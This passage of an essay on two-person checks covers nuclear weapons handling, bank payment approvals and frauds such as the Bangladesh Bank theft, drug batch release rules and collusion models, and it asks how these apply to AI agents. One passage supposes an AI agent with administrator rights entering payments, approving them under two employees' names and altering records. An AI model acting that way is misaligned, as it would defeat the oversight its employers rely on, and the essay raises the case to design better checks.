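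One weakness of the inspections was that units could prepare for them. An internal Air Force review under General Polly Peyer found that commanders knew inspection dates up to 18 months ahead and could choose their best people and equipment, according to a written answer to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The review called this "cherry-picking". General Douglas Raaberg, who investigated the flight, found no sign of cherry-picking in the past inspections he examined, so it may not explain what happened at Minot. But an inspection announced that far ahead mainly measures whether a unit can follow the procedure when it is trying to, so it can miss drift in everyday practice.

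Inspections had also narrowed. Some tests of readiness for nuclear war required a unit to prepare only one aircraft, while earlier tests had required the full force in its war plan. Inspectors needed no formal qualification, and the Air Force had no training course for them. Many would have learned the job in the same units they were inspecting, so shortcuts common in those units would have looked normal to them.

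Between September 2007 and April 2008, in the months after the incident, when inspectors should have been most alert, Air Force teams passed 20 of 21 units. Inspectors from a separate body, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, took part in these visits and considered five of the units unsatisfactory. They were evidently less inclined to overlook problems, perhaps because they did not belong to the service they were inspecting. But the Air Force alone set the official ratings, which did not reflect the agency's view, so its independence made little difference.

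### Repairs and whether they lasted

The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed handovers with serial numbers whenever a nuclear-capable cruise missile leaves the storage area, and requiring the base's wing commander to approve every such move. It also recommended that the Air Force store nuclear and inert weapons in separate buildings and make inspections test the whole job. Separate storage is probably the best of these measures, because it keeps even a tired or careless crew with a wrong list from finding a live weapon where it expects an inert one.

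The Air Force had already acted on part of this. Its revised handling instruction of January 2008, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, banned mixed storage and required a placard on every non-nuclear weapon to show its status. It also had one person both account for the munitions and act as their custodian. Combining the jobs makes it clearer who is responsible, but removes a chance for one person to catch another's mistake.

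After this and other incidents, the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general resigned on 5 June 2008. The same day, the defence secretary announced the results of an inquiry into a shipment of sensitive missile components to Taiwan, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008). In October the Air Force announced a single command for all its nuclear bombers and missiles, according to The Black Vault, an archive of released government documents. Before that, bombers and land-based missiles had belonged to separate commands, neither of which focused mainly on nuclear weapons.

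Some of the fixes remain in the current rules. The U.S. Air Force's 2023 safety rules require a system of receipts whenever custody of a nuclear weapon changes during a logistics move. For land-based missiles, they also require a reliable way to tell warheads from test and training shapes. Written rules are limited evidence of what crews do in practice, though, because the crews at Minot had written rules too.

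Welch told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his panel and others had found weaknesses several times since 1992, and that each time the military had made corrections that faded as attention moved elsewhere. He proposed appointing senior officers and officials whose daily work was only the nuclear mission. He pointed to the Navy's nuclear forces and the Air Force's land-based missile crews, which had kept a single mission and largely maintained their discipline.

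## Bank payments: one person enters, another approves

Bank staff who approve a payment see only a record on a screen, unlike the crew at Barksdale, who found the nuclear warheads by looking at the missiles themselves. If everyone misreads the record, or an intruder controls it, a second or third approval may add nothing.

### From entry to reconciliation

Suppose a company asks its bank to send $5 million to a supplier abroad. A payments clerk, the maker, enters the payee, account number, amount and date. The payment then waits until a second employee, the checker, opens it and compares it with the company's instruction. For large sums, a bank may add an approver with more authority, who releases the payment. The software should prevent anyone from approving a payment they entered.

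The payment order then usually travels over Swift (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication), a messaging network owned by the institutions that use it. As Kabir explains in *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* (2023), Swift carries orders between banks but does not move the money. The sending bank keeps an account at another bank, often in New York for dollar payments, and uses the message to instruct that bank to pay from the account. The other bank authenticates the message by confirming whose system it came from, then pays.

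Reconciliation comes last. Staff compare their bank's records with the confirmations and statements the other bank sends back, and investigate any difference. This can catch an error that everyone missed earlier, though the money may have gone by then.

These steps protect a bank only if each compares the payment with something different. A checker who compares it with the company's instruction can catch a mistyped amount but not a forged instruction. Reconciliation can expose a forgery if the statement reaches staff through a channel the forger doesn't control.

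### Barings: one man on both sides

Banks also separate the people who trade from the people who settle trades. Settlement staff, known as the back office, confirm each trade with the other party, record it and arrange payment. A trader who runs the back office can write the records that others use to check him.

Nick Leeson had both jobs at Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. He joined its Singapore futures business in 1992 as general manager and head trader, and also ran the back office. He began hiding losses from unauthorised trades almost at once. The losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. They had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995.

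The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) explained what went wrong, and the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised it for Parliament (Hansard, 1995). In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings did not act. The Singapore firm's outside auditor judged its controls satisfactory that year, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with one man running both trading and the back office.

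Separating the jobs would have made the losses much harder to hide, but Barings could also have found them when Singapore asked London for money. London supplied most of the money that funded the losses, and managers there sent it without independently checking the requests or matching them to known trades. They generally believed they were lending to clients. They did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral, or how supposedly riskless trading could earn such large profits. London also had some information about the account where Leeson hid the losses, but nobody analysed it.

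London was in effect the second approver for every transfer to Singapore, and it looked independent because it was thousands of miles away and had different managers. But an approver can't tell a false request from a true one without checking it against other information. The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone, because legal obstacles kept it from seeing all the documents in Singapore.

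### Three approvals, one misreading

In August 2020 Citibank accidentally wired about $894 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Three people had reviewed and approved the transaction, and all three had misunderstood the same screen. *In Re* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's opinion in the lawsuit that followed, describes what each of them believed.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, which meant collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August it intended to pay the lenders only some interest. One group of lenders was exchanging its share of the loan for a share in a new one. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to process the exchange in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off. The person entering it then had to direct the principal to a "wash account",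 which keeps the money inside the bank.

By default, Flexcube sent any payment out of the bank by wire. To prevent this, Citibank's manual required staff to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker filled in only "principal", believing this was enough.

Citibank's "six-eye" rule required two more people to review the transaction. The maker emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker looked at the transaction, made the same mistake about the fields, and passed it to a senior manager in Delaware with a note that the principal was "set to Wash". The manager also believed the one field was sufficient.

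These checks were primed, as when a nurse tells a colleague the dose before asking for confirmation. But even an approver who had received no emails would probably have passed the payment. All three understood what was supposed to happen and thought the setting they saw would achieve it. This is what Swain and Guttmann's handbook calls complete dependence, and a fourth approver with the same training would have added little.

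Revlon had sent Citibank enough money to cover the interest, so someone could have caught the mistake by comparing that amount with the total due to leave the bank. The approvers would not have needed to understand the three fields if the software had shown them plainly that $894 million was about to go to outside lenders.

Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $500 million refused. The loan was not due for three years, Revlon appeared deeply insolvent, and shares of the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of their face value, so the mistake saved them from a likely loss. A district court let them keep the money in 2021. Two years into the litigation, in September 2022, an appeals court overturned that ruling because the lenders had notice of the mistake and Revlon did not yet owe them repayment.

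### The third employee at Citi

In April 2024 Citi credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Fortune (2025), relaying a report in the *Financial Times*, the error was missed by both a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning. A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the transaction posted, and Citi reversed the credit several hours later.

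The third employee, who was not another approver, had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and so was looking at the transaction's effect, while the first two had looked at the transaction itself. The case is a good argument for reconciling accounts quickly, but a weaker one for requiring a third signature, since the mistaken Revlon payment had three.

Citi called the credit an inputting error and said that a payment so large would not have gone through anyway, according to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*. If so, an automatic limit would have protected the bank after two people missed the error. A similar limit would have been more useful at the point of entry, because no bank customer is owed $81 trillion. Lang's *Bank error in your favor* (2025) notes that Citi reportedly had ten near misses of at least $1 billion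 that year. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many payments Citi's checkers handled and how many errors they caught.

### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Unlike the Citi cases, in which everyone was honest, the Bangladesh Bank case was a theft. On Thursday 4 February 2016, after the close of business in Dhaka, thieves used the central bank's computers to send 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders totaled $951 million, about two-thirds of Bangladesh Bank's average balance there.

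The thieves had been preparing for more than a year. According to an FBI affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice, the break-in began with emails that arrived in early 2015, apparently from a job seeker. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the contents of a link in the emails. By March the intruders had a hidden way back into the network, and in May somebody opened accounts in the Philippines under false names. On 29 January 2016 the intruders reached the system that connected the bank to Swift. US investigators attribute the theft to North Korean hackers.

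Bangladesh Bank's Swift computers were connected to the open internet without a firewall, and police investigators found that its local networks relied on second-hand $10 switches.

That April, Swift told its customers that the attackers had, in most cases, obtained valid credentials of operators allowed to create and approve messages, then impersonated those operators to send messages, as Bushell-Embling reported in *Swift bank transfer system compromised* (2016). A maker-checker procedure offers no protection against this, because a single intruder can make both the entry and the approval while the system records them as the work of two employees. Published accounts do not establish whose credentials the thieves used at Bangladesh Bank, but the FBI found that they could create, authenticate and send messages that appeared to be the bank's own.

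The thieves also interfered with reconciliation. Researchers at the defence contractor BAE Systems found software that could delete records of outgoing orders from the bank's database, intercept incoming confirmations and alter account balances. It also tampered with the printed copies, according to Fortune's *These Cyber Thieves Hacked the Heart of the Global Financial System* (2016). The printouts came from the same compromised system, so they were not a separate record. BAE found the software in an online collection of malicious programs and had not examined the bank's servers, but it was highly confident that the software was linked to the theft because someone had uploaded it from Bangladesh and it contained detailed information about the bank's operations.

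### What stopped most of the money

No control inside Bangladesh Bank stopped any of the 35 orders. The New York Fed first rejected all of them, but only because they were wrongly formatted. The thieves corrected the format and sent them again later that day. The Hill's *New York Fed initially blocked transfers in $81 million bank heist* reports that the Fed then paid five orders, worth $101 million, and held the other 30 for a review of possible sanctions violations, realising only later that they were fraudulent.

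Luck played a large part in the sanctions review. Some of the money was going to a bank branch whose address included the word "Jupiter". Das and Spicer, two Reuters reporters, found that this was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The Fed did not pay out $850 million, and the match helped to stop most of that amount.

A fifth payment, $20 million for a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, was stopped later in the chain of banks. According to the FBI affidavit, the receiving bank stopped it. According to Kabir, that bank, Pan Asia, thought the sum too large for Sri Lanka and referred it to Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment and stopped it over a misspelling. In both accounts, the staff who stopped the payment worked outside Bangladesh Bank and could judge it without relying on Bangladesh Bank's records.

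The New York Fed had less reason to look closely. A Fed executive said staff had "acted properly" in releasing the money because the thieves had valid credentials, according to Fortune (2016). The Fed's standard contract made it liable for an unauthorised payment only if it ignored the agreed authentication procedure or acted in bad faith, The Express Tribune reports. A Reuters investigation in The Daily Star reported that the Fed had no system for spotting possible fraud in real time and sometimes checked payments only after making them. Like a missile crew authenticating a launch order, the Fed was confirming the source of the orders without judging whether they made sense.

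Nobody was available to correct the mistake quickly. Fed staff tried to contact Bangladesh Bank about the large sums, but Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time Bangladesh Bank discovered the problem and sent questions, it was the weekend in New York. On Monday 8 February, Bangladesh Bank asked Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that had received the remaining $81 million, to stop payment, but RCBC was closed for the Chinese New Year.

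Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed in a US lawsuit against RCBC and others, alleges that nearly all the money had left the four accounts by 9 February. It also alleges that RCBC had missed an earlier warning. RCBC automatically sent a welcome letter to each new customer, and in the summer of 2015 four of the five letters to the false account holders came back undelivered. The branch was supposed to investigate and report, but did neither. If this is right, RCBC had evidence six months before the theft that the account holders were false.

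Most of the $81 million passed through casinos in the Philippines. Bangladesh has recovered about $15 million from there.

### An investigation in its eleventh year

It is still unclear whether anyone inside Bangladesh Bank helped the thieves. Kabir writes that investigators blamed five officials for negligence that exposed the computers, but that does not mean the officials took part. The evidence may also be damaged. The bank did not file a police case until more than five weeks after the theft, and a former lead investigator has said that an unauthorised foreign IT firm and some local people reached the scene before the police.

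In June 2026 the Bangladeshi newspaper Naya Diganta's report *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন* described a draft charge sheet of about 10,000 pages. The draft accuses 64 people and institutions, including ten Bangladeshis, one of them the central bank's former governor. Police had sent it to the attorney general's office for a legal opinion and said their work was finished. No court has tested the allegations.

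Investigators missed the 25 November 2026 deadline for giving the court the police report, and the judge postponed it for the hundredth time, to 30 December (bdnews24.com, 2026).

Whether an insider let the thieves in affects which repairs to make. If one did, better vetting and closer supervision of system administrators might have prevented the theft. If not, the theft shows that outsiders can satisfy a two-person rule without corrupting anyone.

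### When two approvals count as one

Two approvals made through one compromised system should count as a single approval. Maker-checker software can confirm that two accounts approved a payment, but an intruder who controls the system can use both accounts or change what both people see.

Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one approver's account, independently of the others. The chance of taking over two approvers' accounts is then 1 in 10,000. Now add a 0.5% chance that an intruder takes over a system both approvers use, which would compromise both approvals. If p is the chance for one account and s the chance for the shared system, the chance of compromising both approvals is s + (1 − s) × p², or about 51 in 10,000. This is about 51 times the chance without the shared system.

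Adding a third approver on the same system reduces the figure only from 51 to 50, while halving the risk to the shared system reduces it to 26. The formula has the same form as the handbook's formulas for human error, and here too separating the approvers helps more than adding another. The percentages are invented, and no bank has published real ones, but the conclusion holds whenever the shared system is much easier to take over than two separate accounts.

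Two approvers who use separate computers still share a weak point if one administrator can change the settings on both. They also share one if they read the payment from the same database, even if their computers have different administrators. In 2025, thieves exploited a shared system of this kind to rob the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although its transfers needed several signatures. Collusion is a different problem because the approvals do come from different people, as in the fraud by staff at India's Punjab National Bank.

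An AI agent with administrator rights over a company's payment system would have the kind of control that the thieves gained at Bangladesh Bank. It could enter a payment, approve it under two employees' names and alter the records afterwards. Employees' approvals would be a real check on the agent only if the company kept it out of the approval system.

### Call-backs, limits and separate systems

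After the theft, the New York Fed and Bangladesh Bank added an out-of-band check, under which the Fed would act on a Swift order from Dhaka only after confirming it by voice. A thief who controlled the bank's computers would then also have had to deceive someone over the phone. Fortune (2016) reported that by August 2016 the two sides were already planning to withdraw the extra measures and go back to using Swift alone, which a source described as "normalizing" their communications.

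Calling about every payment is slow, which probably explains why the check did not last. A bank could instead call only about payments that are unusually large or go to a new payee. The caller needs a phone number from the bank's own files, since a thief can put a false one in the request. The bank must also hold the payment until somebody answers. The Fed's questions in February 2016 did not protect the money it had already paid.

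Limits work even when nobody is available to answer a phone. The New York Fed could have held any set of orders that would take most of the money in a central bank's account in one day, whoever appeared to have approved them. It could also have held payments of $20 million or $30 million from a central bank to private individuals, since such payments must be rare. Limits like these sometimes delay a genuine payment, and an intruder who learns them can keep payments below them. But they would turn one large theft into many small ones, giving the bank time to detect the theft when it reconciles its accounts.

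Swift's *The Evolving Cyber Threat to the Banking Community*, published after the theft, recommends screening outgoing payments against strict rules and checking confirmations and statements afterwards. It also advises banks to isolate their most critical systems from the internet and divide access so that no single operator can expose them to abuse.

The same paper describes a later attack that shows why dividing access may not be enough. The intruders obtained administrator rights, watched staff for several months and altered the bank's software so that it no longer enforced its extra log-in check. They then sent payment orders to banks in several countries in about three hours, on the night before a public holiday. A stronger log-in for each approver would have helped little, because the intruders controlled the software that checked log-ins. The bank limited the damage by spotting the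 false payments quickly and contacting authorities abroad, who froze the money.

### Swift's security programme

Swift turned its advice into the Customer Security Programme, a set of controls for every institution on its network. An early version had 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls, according to Swift's *Updates to the Policy provide further clarity and additional information*. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, according to Deloitte. Between July and December each year, every institution must declare whether it complies, and an independent assessor must support the declaration. Other institutions can ask to see a bank's declaration before deciding how far to trust its orders.

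This gives banks a reason to care about security. Bangladesh Bank and the New York Fed largely lacked that reason in 2016, when neither had to prove anything to the other. But the assessor may be a separate team within the same institution, and an assessment at a known time of year has the same weakness as the Air Force's announced inspections. Swift counts controls, not thefts prevented, so its figures can't show how well the programme works.

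The main change in 2026 concerns payments that start in other software. Many companies and banks no longer type payments into a Swift screen. Their accounting or treasury systems create the payments and pass them on through a program that Swift calls a customer client connector. Protecting these connectors used to be recommended and is now mandatory, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*. Only organisations that still enter every payment by hand are exempt.

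This closes part of a gap that maker-checker leaves open. If an intruder changes a payee's account number in the accounting system, the payment reaches Swift correctly formatted, and approvers who look only at the payment screen see nothing wrong. An AI agent that starts payments would normally send them through a connector too. Securing the connector helps ensure the payment arrives as the agent wrote it, but does not check whether the agent should have written it.

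## Medicine release: second-person checks and the certifying signature

Drug makers check each batch twice. First, as one worker measures and mixes the ingredients, another checks the work. Then, before the batch goes on sale, someone who did not make it reviews the written record and decides whether to release it. US rules let a machine replace one of the two workers in the first check, so they are an existing legal precedent for pairing a machine with a human.

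### Two people at each significant step

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets minimum standards for making medicines, published in the online federal code as eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978). One person must prepare and sign a master production record, which lists the ingredients, their weights and the instructions, and a second person must independently check and sign it. Each batch has its own record, which starts as a copy of the master. Staff add dates, weights, test results and names to it as they work.

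Suppose a batch of tablets needs two kilograms of an active ingredient. One worker weighs it into a container. A second worker checks the container to confirm that the quality unit has released the ingredient for use, that the weight matches the batch record and that the label is correct. Later, one person adds the ingredient to the mix and another verifies it. The batch record must identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it.

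The second worker can verify the weight independently by putting the container back on the scales. Adding the ingredient is harder to check afterwards, because white powders look much alike in a mixer. The second worker may have to watch it being added, and people who watch a colleague follow a procedure tend to assume the colleague got it right.

Calculating the yield gives the factory another chance to catch a mistake. At the end of each phase, one person calculates the amount of product made as a percentage of what the ingredients should have produced, and a second person independently verifies the figure. If a worker leaves five kilograms of filler out of a 100-kilogram batch, the yield will be about 5% short even if two people initialled the step. Reconciliation serves the same purpose in a bank. If the worker used the right weight of the wrong powder, the yield would be normal and only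 a laboratory test could reveal the mistake.

### The signature before sale

US drug companies must have a quality control unit with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Before a batch is released, the unit must review and approve the batch's production records. It must also make sure someone thoroughly investigates any unexplained discrepancy, such as a yield outside the set limits, and extends the investigation to other batches that might have the same problem.

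The EU assigns certification to an individual. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously at his disposal". The Qualified Person certifies in a register that each batch meets the directive's requirements, and the register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out what that signature means in practice. The Qualified Person must carry out certain duties personally. Other people can perform another 21, including some that concern starting materials, according to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, a summary for the industry. For these, the Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system, but needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

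Certification by a Qualified Person is quite different from a two-key vault, where the keyholders act together and can see what each other is doing. The Qualified Person comes in after the work is over and usually learns about it from records that other people wrote. The factory can make a batch but can't sell it without the Qualified Person, who can block a batch but can't make one. In Anderson's terms, they handle different parts of the same transaction.

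A certifier who signs alone is clearly answerable but has nobody to back them up. The Qualified Person's independence is also limited, because the manufacturer pays them and the directive lets a licence holder with the right qualifications take on the role personally.

On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *EU Pharma Package* (2025), the reform includes a new directive that repeals the 2001 one, and companies were expected to have 24 months to adapt after adoption. The reform keeps the Qualified Person, and *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* notes that an annex now sets out the conditions for becoming one.

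### False dates and an unseen virus

A certifier who works from records knows only what is in them. In May 2013 the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in penalties and settlements. The subsidiary admitted giving the FDA false dates for stability tests, which show whether a drug stays within its specifications as it ages. The US Justice Department said that the company had run some tests weeks or months after the reported dates, and others within a few days of each other instead of months apart.

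A reviewer who saw only the reported dates had no reason to object, because a false record of a proper test looks the same as a true one. The reviewer would have needed a source that the people writing the reports did not control, such as the test instrument's log, to catch the lie. The admission concerned what the company told the FDA, so it is better evidence about distant reviewers than about on-site quality staff, who could have checked the instruments.

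Accurate records can also fail to show a problem. In early 2021 Emergent BioSolutions was making the main ingredient of both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca covid-19 vaccines at one plant in Baltimore. Virus for the AstraZeneca vaccine got into a Johnson & Johnson batch large enough for up to 15 million doses. Johnson & Johnson found the contamination through testing before any of the batch reached the public. Two workers could have truthfully initialled every line of the batch record without knowing that virus had travelled from one production area to the other.

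Johnson & Johnson caught the error by examining the vaccine itself, as the Barksdale crew had done with the missiles. FDA inspectors later faulted Emergent for not thoroughly reviewing staff movements as a possible source of the contamination, and saw no assurance that other batches were unaffected. The US government had AstraZeneca's production moved out of the plant. Separating the two vaccines, like storing nuclear and inert missiles in different buildings, protects against a mistake that no signer notices.

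### When a machine takes one of the two places

When the FDA wrote its standards in 1978, it accepted that a machine could add ingredients if a person verified that the machine was working properly. Companies kept asking how this fitted with rules that called for two people. The agency issued a rule to settle the matter in December 2007, withdrew it after significant objections, and published a final version the following September. *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008) contains the new text and the agency's reply to each comment.

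The new provision, 21 CFR 211.68(c), lets automated equipment meet a requirement that one person perform an operation and another check it, provided that "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". It applies to weighing and adding ingredients, calculating yield, and cleaning and maintaining major equipment. It also applies to the rule that the batch record must identify who performed and who checked each significant step. If a machine performed the step, the record need only identify the person who checked it.

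A company that uses the provision has to meet the code's other conditions for automated equipment:

- The equipment must do its job satisfactorily, and the company must routinely calibrate, inspect or check it under a written programme and keep the results.
- Only authorised staff may change the production records in the computer.
- Staff must check the data going in and coming out, with a frequency that depends on how complex and reliable the system is.
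- The company must keep a secure backup of the data, with limited exceptions.

The human checker must have suitable education, training or experience, but may be the machine's operator. Some cleaning machines need an operator to choose the right programme from a menu. The FDA decided that choosing the programme does not count as performing the cleaning, so the operator signs once, after the machine finishes. An operator who chose the wrong programme could therefore be the only person to confirm that the cleaning went properly. A bank, by contrast, would not let a clerk approve a payment they had set up.

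The agency's case for keeping a person involved dates from a 1995 rule, in which it argued that "no automated system exists that can completely substitute for human oversight and supervision". A computer malfunction could destroy critical information or cause a serious production error that puts a bad drug on the market. In 2008 the agency still held this view, even for well-tested systems with real-time alarms. It gave no figures for how often the machines failed or how often a human checker noticed. The policy is sensible, but like Swain and Guttmann's dependence levels, it rests on judgement.

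### What the FDA refused

Some companies wanted to reverse the roles, with a person doing the work and a machine checking it. One gave the example of a worker adding an ingredient while a system scans the bar codes on ingredients and equipment to confirm that they belong together. The FDA acknowledged that such a system might be possible but still refused, on the grounds that people must verify steps performed by machines. That reason does not address the suggestion, which concerned steps performed by people.

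The reasoning about dependence favours the companies here. A tired worker's misreading of a label may get past a colleague who is equally tired or trusts the worker, but neither fatigue nor trust affects a scanner. A scanner can still fail in other ways, such as by accepting a correct bar code on a container that someone has filled with the wrong powder. Since the FDA's standards are minimums, a factory can use both a scanner and a second person.

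The agency already lets machines do some checks. Where a company uses cut labels, which are easy to mix up, the eCFR text allows electronic equipment to examine every label. If people inspect hand-applied labels by eye instead, one person must examine them and another must independently verify the result. Checking labels suits a machine because there is one right answer and the machine can compare every label with it.

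Another proposal was to let validation replace the human check. To validate a system, a company tests it thoroughly and documents that it reliably does what it should. One commenter argued that validation was an independent check, and a more reliable one than having someone look at the result. The FDA replied that knowing a system is validated does not show how it performed on a given day. This is a strong answer because a machine that passed every test in January can have a blocked nozzle in June, and a person who checks only its certificate will not discover the blockage.

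The FDA also declined to extend the provision to laboratory records, where one person signs for performing a test and a second reviews the results. It reasoned that someone still has to start the test and make sure the right equipment is working properly, so the machine has not really replaced the first person. Chromatography Online's *2008 Update US GMP* argued that two people seemed excessive for checking results a validated system had generated automatically.

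The agency made the human check less laborious. Its draft had required a person to verify that the machine performed operations "accurately", which some companies took to mean redoing every calculation by hand. The final wording requires only a check that the equipment worked properly. No one has to watch every ingredient being added during a long automated process, as long as the company has an effective system of human oversight. Each manufacturer decides how much checking is suitable, so two factories with the same machine could do very different amounts of checking and both comply.

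### Checking a machine by its own report

One commenter pointed out that when a closed production line adds a liquid automatically, the operator can tell how much went in only by reading the machine's display. The proposed check would be to confirm that the machine reported no errors or alarms. If a faulty sensor caused the machine to add too little, the same sensor could cause it to report the right amount, and the operator would sign for a bad batch.

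For the liquid line, the FDA insisted on human verification without explaining how the operator could provide it. It gave a more useful reply about automatic cleaning, saying that the machine's outputs would normally be important evidence but not necessarily the only evidence. The company should also find out how reliable those outputs are and check them periodically. It could test whether an alarm works, monitor how much cleaning fluid the machine uses, or examine the rinse water separately.

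These are out-of-band checks. A company could do the same with an AI agent that sends payments by having the approver check the bank's own statement as well as the agent's report. The provision does not require this kind of evidence, so a careless manufacturer may accept a signature based only on a green light.

The provision's value as a precedent for AI agents depends heavily on the master production record. Two people sign that record before the machine starts, so the checker can compare the result with an approved instruction. An AI agent that chooses its own action has no such instruction. A person can confirm that the agent sent $40,000 to a supplier as planned without knowing whether anyone should have paid that supplier. The provision also reduces the number of people from two to one, so it supports a single human check on a machine's work but doesn't directly support requiring two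 human co-signers.

The exceptions in Section 211.68(c) do not include the master production record, which is the recipe for the drug. One person must still sign this record by hand and another must independently check and sign it, even if an AI system wrote the first draft. US drug law therefore already requires two human signatures on at least one kind of document that companies now produce with AI.

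### Procedures written by an AI agent

A Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records that were supposed to comply with FDA rules, but did not review them for accuracy and compliance. FDA inspected the company in October 2025 and told the owner in a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*) that this failure was a violation.

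Inspectors also found that the company had sold drugs without process validation, which would have shown that its manufacturing process worked reliably. The company replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. Reading the agent's documents more carefully might not have helped, because a reviewer who can spot a wrong number on the page still needs separate knowledge of the rules to notice that a requirement is missing.

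Purolea's problems went beyond its use of AI. The quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before releasing the drugs, and the company had not tested its finished products for microbes. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI makes a sound factory unsafe, but it shows that a required review gives little protection when the people responsible do not do it. Purolea stopped making drugs, but some of its unexpired products were still on the market.

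If the company resumes production, the FDA will require an authorised person from its quality unit to review and clear any AI output or recommendation that the company uses to comply with manufacturing rules. That puts responsibility in the right place, but a signature from someone who knows no more than the AI agent would meet the wording of the requirement and add little. The person also needs the training that the code already requires for the job.

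The Purolea letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) that earlier letters dealt with whether an AI system counted as a medical device. In the Purolea letter, the FDA instead applied existing manufacturing rules to a company's use of AI.

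### Europe's unfinished AI rules

The EU has chosen to write specific rules. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on its manufacturing guidelines, as RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reported. The drafts included a new Annex 22 on AI and a revised Annex 11 on computer systems in general. Annex 11 would grow from five pages to 19, according to BioProcess Online (2025).

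Draft Annex 22 covers only static, deterministic models, as cgmptrend's *Annex 22* (2025) explains. A static model does not change once it is in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. A company can test such a model and expect it to behave the same way later, much as it would with a weighing machine. The model can still be inaccurate and repeat the same mistake on every batch.

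*What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* says the draft would require companies to define what a model is for, set measures of how well it must perform, and monitor it in use, with procedures for human review where necessary. Scilife, a software vendor, adds that the draft requires independent test data and independence among staff. Independence matters here, as it does in human checking, because a model will look better than it is if its developers test it on the examples they used to train it.

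Large language models, the technology behind most AI agents, have been a main point of dispute. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation argued that the guidance should not ban particular technologies outright and should instead set requirements based on the risk of the task. The case for this is good where a qualified person checks every output against other evidence, but much weaker where the company would rely on having tested the model beforehand.

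The consultation closed in October 2025, but a year later Annex 22 was still a draft, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). In November 2026 the committee of PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates that helped write the draft, supported setting up a group of AI experts, according to the publisher of Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment*. Until Annex 22 takes effect, manufacturers that use AI must follow Annex 11, which dates from 2011.

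## Collusion between co-signers

A second signature protects against wrongdoing only if the second person is willing to withhold it or report the wrongdoing. Co-signers collude when they agree, openly or tacitly, to approve what the rule exists to stop. Some do it for money and others out of loyalty to a colleague.

### The price of silence

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of an owner who employs a worker and a supervisor to watch the worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the worker wants to hide, and can report it or conceal it, but cannot forge it. In Tirole's version the secret is how productive the worker is, but the same reasoning applies to fraud. A supervisor who cares only about money reports the worker only if

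R > k × B

where R is the supervisor's reward for reporting and B is the most the worker would pay for silence. Economists added k in later versions of the model. It is the fraction of a bribe that is worth anything to the person who takes it, and it is usually below 1 because bribes are risky to accept and awkward to spend.

Suppose a clerk would pay up to $100,000 to get a false invoice approved, and each dollar of the bribe is worth 60 cents to the approver. The employer would have to offer the approver more than $60,000 to report the clerk. Few employers pay approvers anything for refusing an invoice, so under this model a modest bribe would usually be enough.

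Punishment can replace part of the reward. If an audit would catch a silent approver one time in ten, and being caught would cost the approver $300,000, the approver expects to lose $30,000 by keeping quiet, and the reward only needs to exceed $30,000. If the audit would catch the approver one time in four, the expected loss is $75,000 and no reward is needed. Relying on punishment is usually better, because a large reward gives staff a reason to stage a fraud and split the reward.

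A second approver should also help, since the clerk now has to bribe two people to stay silent. With no audit, a reward just over $30,000 for each approver would raise the total bribe above what the clerk could afford. This assumes that each approver bargains alone and would take the reward if it were worth more than the bribe.

The clerk could also pay the approver before there is anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money in advance to stop monitoring. This collusion is harder to prove, because an approver who never opened the invoice can truthfully say they saw nothing wrong with it, and a bribed approver looks the same as a lazy one.

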